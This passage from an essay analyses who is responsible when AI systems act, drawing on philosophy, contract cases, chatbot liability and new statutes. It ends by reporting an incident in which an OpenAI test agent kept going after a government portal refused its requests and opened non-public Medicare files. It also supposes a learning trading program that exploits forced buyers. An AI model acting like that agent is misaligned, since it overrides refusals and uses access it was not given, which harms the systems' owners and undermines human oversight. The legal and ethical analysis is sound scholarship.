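The condition doesn't specify whose reasons matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this is a moral question, and that a system can be under human control while serving bad ends. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it and is therefore culpable. Likewise, if the firm had rewarded the software for earning commission, the booking would have tracked the firm's reasons. The firm would have had ample control even though the traveller had none, so there would be no responsibility gap. The condition helps to identify whose act the booking was, but whose act it should have been is a separate question.

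Tracing requires the same person to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. In a military example, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business. The commanders know that they will have to answer for its use but overestimate what it can do. Because no one has both kinds of understanding, there is a gap in responsibility.

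The booking could easily fit this pattern. An engineer knows that the software gives nearly all the weight to price, but assumes that customers who dislike stopovers will say so. The traveller knows that she will have to live with the ticket, but thinks that the software understands "sensible" as she does. A confirmation screen would solve much of the problem, because she would then know both what the purchase involved and that it was hers. A sentence on page nine of the terms of use would not, at least if the aim is for someone to really understand. Putting a person in the loop is not enough either, as the case of the employee with 400 refusals a day showed.

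Users have some duty to check as well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that pilots should make sure before take-off that the aircraft's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. Designers have to make such a check possible without undue difficulty. A traveller who hands over her credit card could reasonably spend a minute checking the settings, if one of them shows what the software prioritises.

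The phrase "in a position to understand" makes the tracing condition easier to meet than it may appear. The designers of the CoinRun training didn't know that their system would run past the coin, but they could have found out by moving the coin in a test. If being able to find out counts as being in a position to understand, many more acts can be traced to a person than Matthias's argument suggests. If it doesn't, developers can avoid responsibility by not testing. It seems better to count it, at least where the test is easy to run and the possible harm is serious.

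### Collaborators and group agents

If the software is an instrument, the people who made it and used it are responsible. People are still responsible if we call it a collaborator. A human travel agent who booked the stopover would bear much of the responsibility, because he could have asked the traveller what she meant and could explain himself afterwards. The software can't bear that share, so people have to, as Nyholm and his critic largely agree. Here it falls mainly to the firm, which did most of the supervising.

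The traveller and her software probably don't form a group agent, but the booking firm may well be one, with software doing work that clerks used to do. Perhaps one engineer knew that the software favoured low fares and another knew that it paid without asking. As with the contaminated blood products in Britain, the organisation could then be to blame even if each employee had a decent excuse. (On Storrs-Fox's view, this works only while people still play a suitable part in what the firm does.)

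Tracing is stricter on this point, because knowledge scattered across different people doesn't satisfy it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want an individual who is able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just someone to blame afterwards. The two ideas are compatible, because a firm can be culpable for failing to put anyone in that position.

### Whose knowledge counts in a contract

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what a company knew when its program made contracts that no human looked at.

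B2C2 used a program to trade cryptocurrencies on Quoine's platform. The program normally calculated prices from other people's offers, but its programmer had set it to ask for 10 bitcoin per ether when there were too few offers. In April 2017 a fault removed most of the offers from the platform, which then forced some customers who had borrowed ether to buy it back at any price. They paid B2C2 about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. Quoine cancelled these trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

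Under the law that applied, a contract can fail if one side was fundamentally mistaken and the other side knew it. The majority of the judges held that a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, has no knowledge. They therefore considered what the programmer had known, from the time he wrote the program until the trades. The contracts would have failed if he had known that only a mistaken person would accept his price, and had meant to profit from this. The majority found that he hadn't, so the contracts stood. Jonathan Mance dissented because he thought the test was what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

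Determinism seems less important here than the majority's reasoning suggests. The programmer's knowledge is a good guide only if he actually considered the term in dispute. A trained network with fixed parameters and no random sampling is deterministic, but its makers may never have thought about any of the prices it sets. A program that picks at random from ten prices isn't deterministic, but the programmer who typed them in has thought about all ten.

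Suppose that B2C2 had used a learning program, rewarded it for profit, and never noticed that it had learned to raise its prices enormously whenever forced buyers had no other seller. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the program might well have intended to exploit them. The contracts would still stand under the majority's test, because the programmer knew nothing about it. B2C2 would be better off than if a human trader had spotted the same opportunity, and it would have a good reason not to examine what its program had learned.

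The majority's test could avoid some of this, because it counts what the programmer learned after writing the program. If he saw such trades in the records and left the program running, he knew enough. Mance's test fits a learning program more easily, since it doesn't depend on what the programmer had in mind. The trial judge limited his reasoning to programs that only follow their instructions, and left open how the law should treat one that might have a mind of its own.

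The Lisbon booking shows another limit of relying on the programmer's knowledge. B2C2's programmer worked for B2C2, so it was natural to treat his knowledge as the company's. But suppose an airline mistakenly lists a €2,000 seat for €2 and the traveller's software buys it. She hasn't seen the fare, and the software's developers work for a firm that isn't a party to her contract with the airline. It would be strange if her right to the seat depended on what one of those developers was thinking when he chose a training method.

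### Liability without intention

Many legal rules don't depend on anyone's intention. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on the airline's website had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which didn't allow refunds after travel. Air Canada denied that it was liable for what the chatbot told him. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate.

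Moffatt received about C$650 in damages. This tribunal's decisions don't bind courts. The tribunal didn't examine how the chatbot worked, and didn't need to, because its reasoning depends on how careful the airline was and would also apply to a machine that learned its answers.

California has excluded a similar excuse by statute. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. An injured person still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. The booking firm can therefore still use a weaker form of Matthias's argument, that nobody could have foreseen the result. Whether this succeeds may depend on whether the court considers the foreseeability of this particular flight or of bad flights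 in general.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which now counts software as a product, does not require proof of fault for the harms it covers. An injured person must show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Member states must bring their laws into line by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date.

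This is nearly the opposite of Matthias's conclusion, although some room for his excuse remains, because a manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive does not help the traveller, because it covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not a wasted fare or a lost client.

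The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin offer a general justification for rules of this kind in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Much of the law makes liability depend on intention, so if AI systems have no intentions, people could escape liability by having a system act for them. Ayres and Balkin propose judging the system's conduct by objective standards and applying the consequences to the people and organisations that build and use it. A court might, for example, presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable results of its conduct, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability. They add that the law often requires proof of a bad intention to protect human freedom, as when it shields journalists who make honest mistakes, and that a program has no such freedom to protect.

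The proposal doesn't depend on whether AI systems have intentions, although the paper's title denies that they do. Someone who follows Dennett and thinks that the booking software really wants the lowest fare can still agree that the firm's liability shouldn't depend on what the software wants. The proposal is easiest to accept when the result is compensation. It is harder to accept for a criminal conviction, which normally also expresses blame, because a presumed intention is a poor basis for blaming anyone.

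### The Medicare portal

An Australian case raised the question of criminal law. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, and the agent's task was to find information about public spending on medicine. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

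"Our models took actions we did not intend," a spokesperson for OpenAI said. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that nobody was responsible. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the portal had refused the agent's requests and that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer, if you like". Both statements can be true. If the agent had found the figures on a public page, it would presumably have left the other files alone. If so, opening those files was a means to its goal, and by Ward and colleagues' definition the agent intended to open them, even though the company didn't intend it to.

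This case is simpler than the Lisbon booking in one respect, because OpenAI built the model, set the task and ran the test, so it can't pass responsibility to a customer or supplier. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent also lacked the safeguards typical of public models. If so, the company chose to let a less restricted system act on other people's websites. It would then be responsible for taking that risk even if it didn't foresee that this portal would be involved. How serious the fault was depends on what the company knew in June, which outsiders can't easily judge.

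The agent carried on after a refusal, so it wasn't tracking the reasons of the people who ran the portal. If OpenAI wanted its agents to respect such refusals, the agent wasn't tracking the company's reasons either. As for tracing, people at OpenAI were presumably able to understand what such an agent might do, but nobody seems to have noticed what it did until a review in August.

Much of what OpenAI apologised for was its own conduct after the incident. It had documented the incident by 12 August but notified the Australian government only on 10 September, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to checking the facts. By the end of September it had apologised and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare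 hack, creates task force* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, "We should have handled our responsibilities better." There is no responsibility gap for the delay, because people knew about the incident for 29 days and decided when to report it.

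Kwon took a different position on the access itself. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he calls it accidental and contrasts it with what people who deliberately misuse agents might do. He also agreed that the Australians might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't told them. This exposes a weakness in any account based on answerability. The lorry driver's victims know there has been an accident, but here the people with a right to an explanation didn't know there was anything to explain. The company took responsibility voluntarily, roughly as Kiener recommends, but it could have kept quiet.

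The government was also partly at fault. The email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. This fits Kiener's picture of abundance, since Services Australia, which runs the portal, also had a duty to guard against intrusions. But poor security doesn't excuse an intruder or whoever sent the intruder.

Whether anyone committed a crime is harder to say. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the incident "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken", and that a task force would also examine whether the law suits such cases. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person who gains unauthorised access to restricted data commits an offence only if she intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. If OpenAI's account is right, this is the kind of case that worries Ayres and Balkin, because no employee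 intended the access, and the agent, which may have intended it in Ward and colleagues' sense, isn't a person whom a court could convict.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* lists mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and possible changes to the criminal law for "serious misconduct". OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that for now they could decide for themselves whether to report. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

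Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, an aggregator's copy of a news report, adds that officials will consider a "failure to prevent" offence and that OpenAI will probably face no penalty for the June incident. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery. A company commits it if someone acting for the company pays a bribe for its benefit, even if nobody in charge intended the bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Under a similar offence for AI agents, a court would have to decide which precautions were adequate when the company tested its model, but it could do so without deciding whether the agent intended anything.
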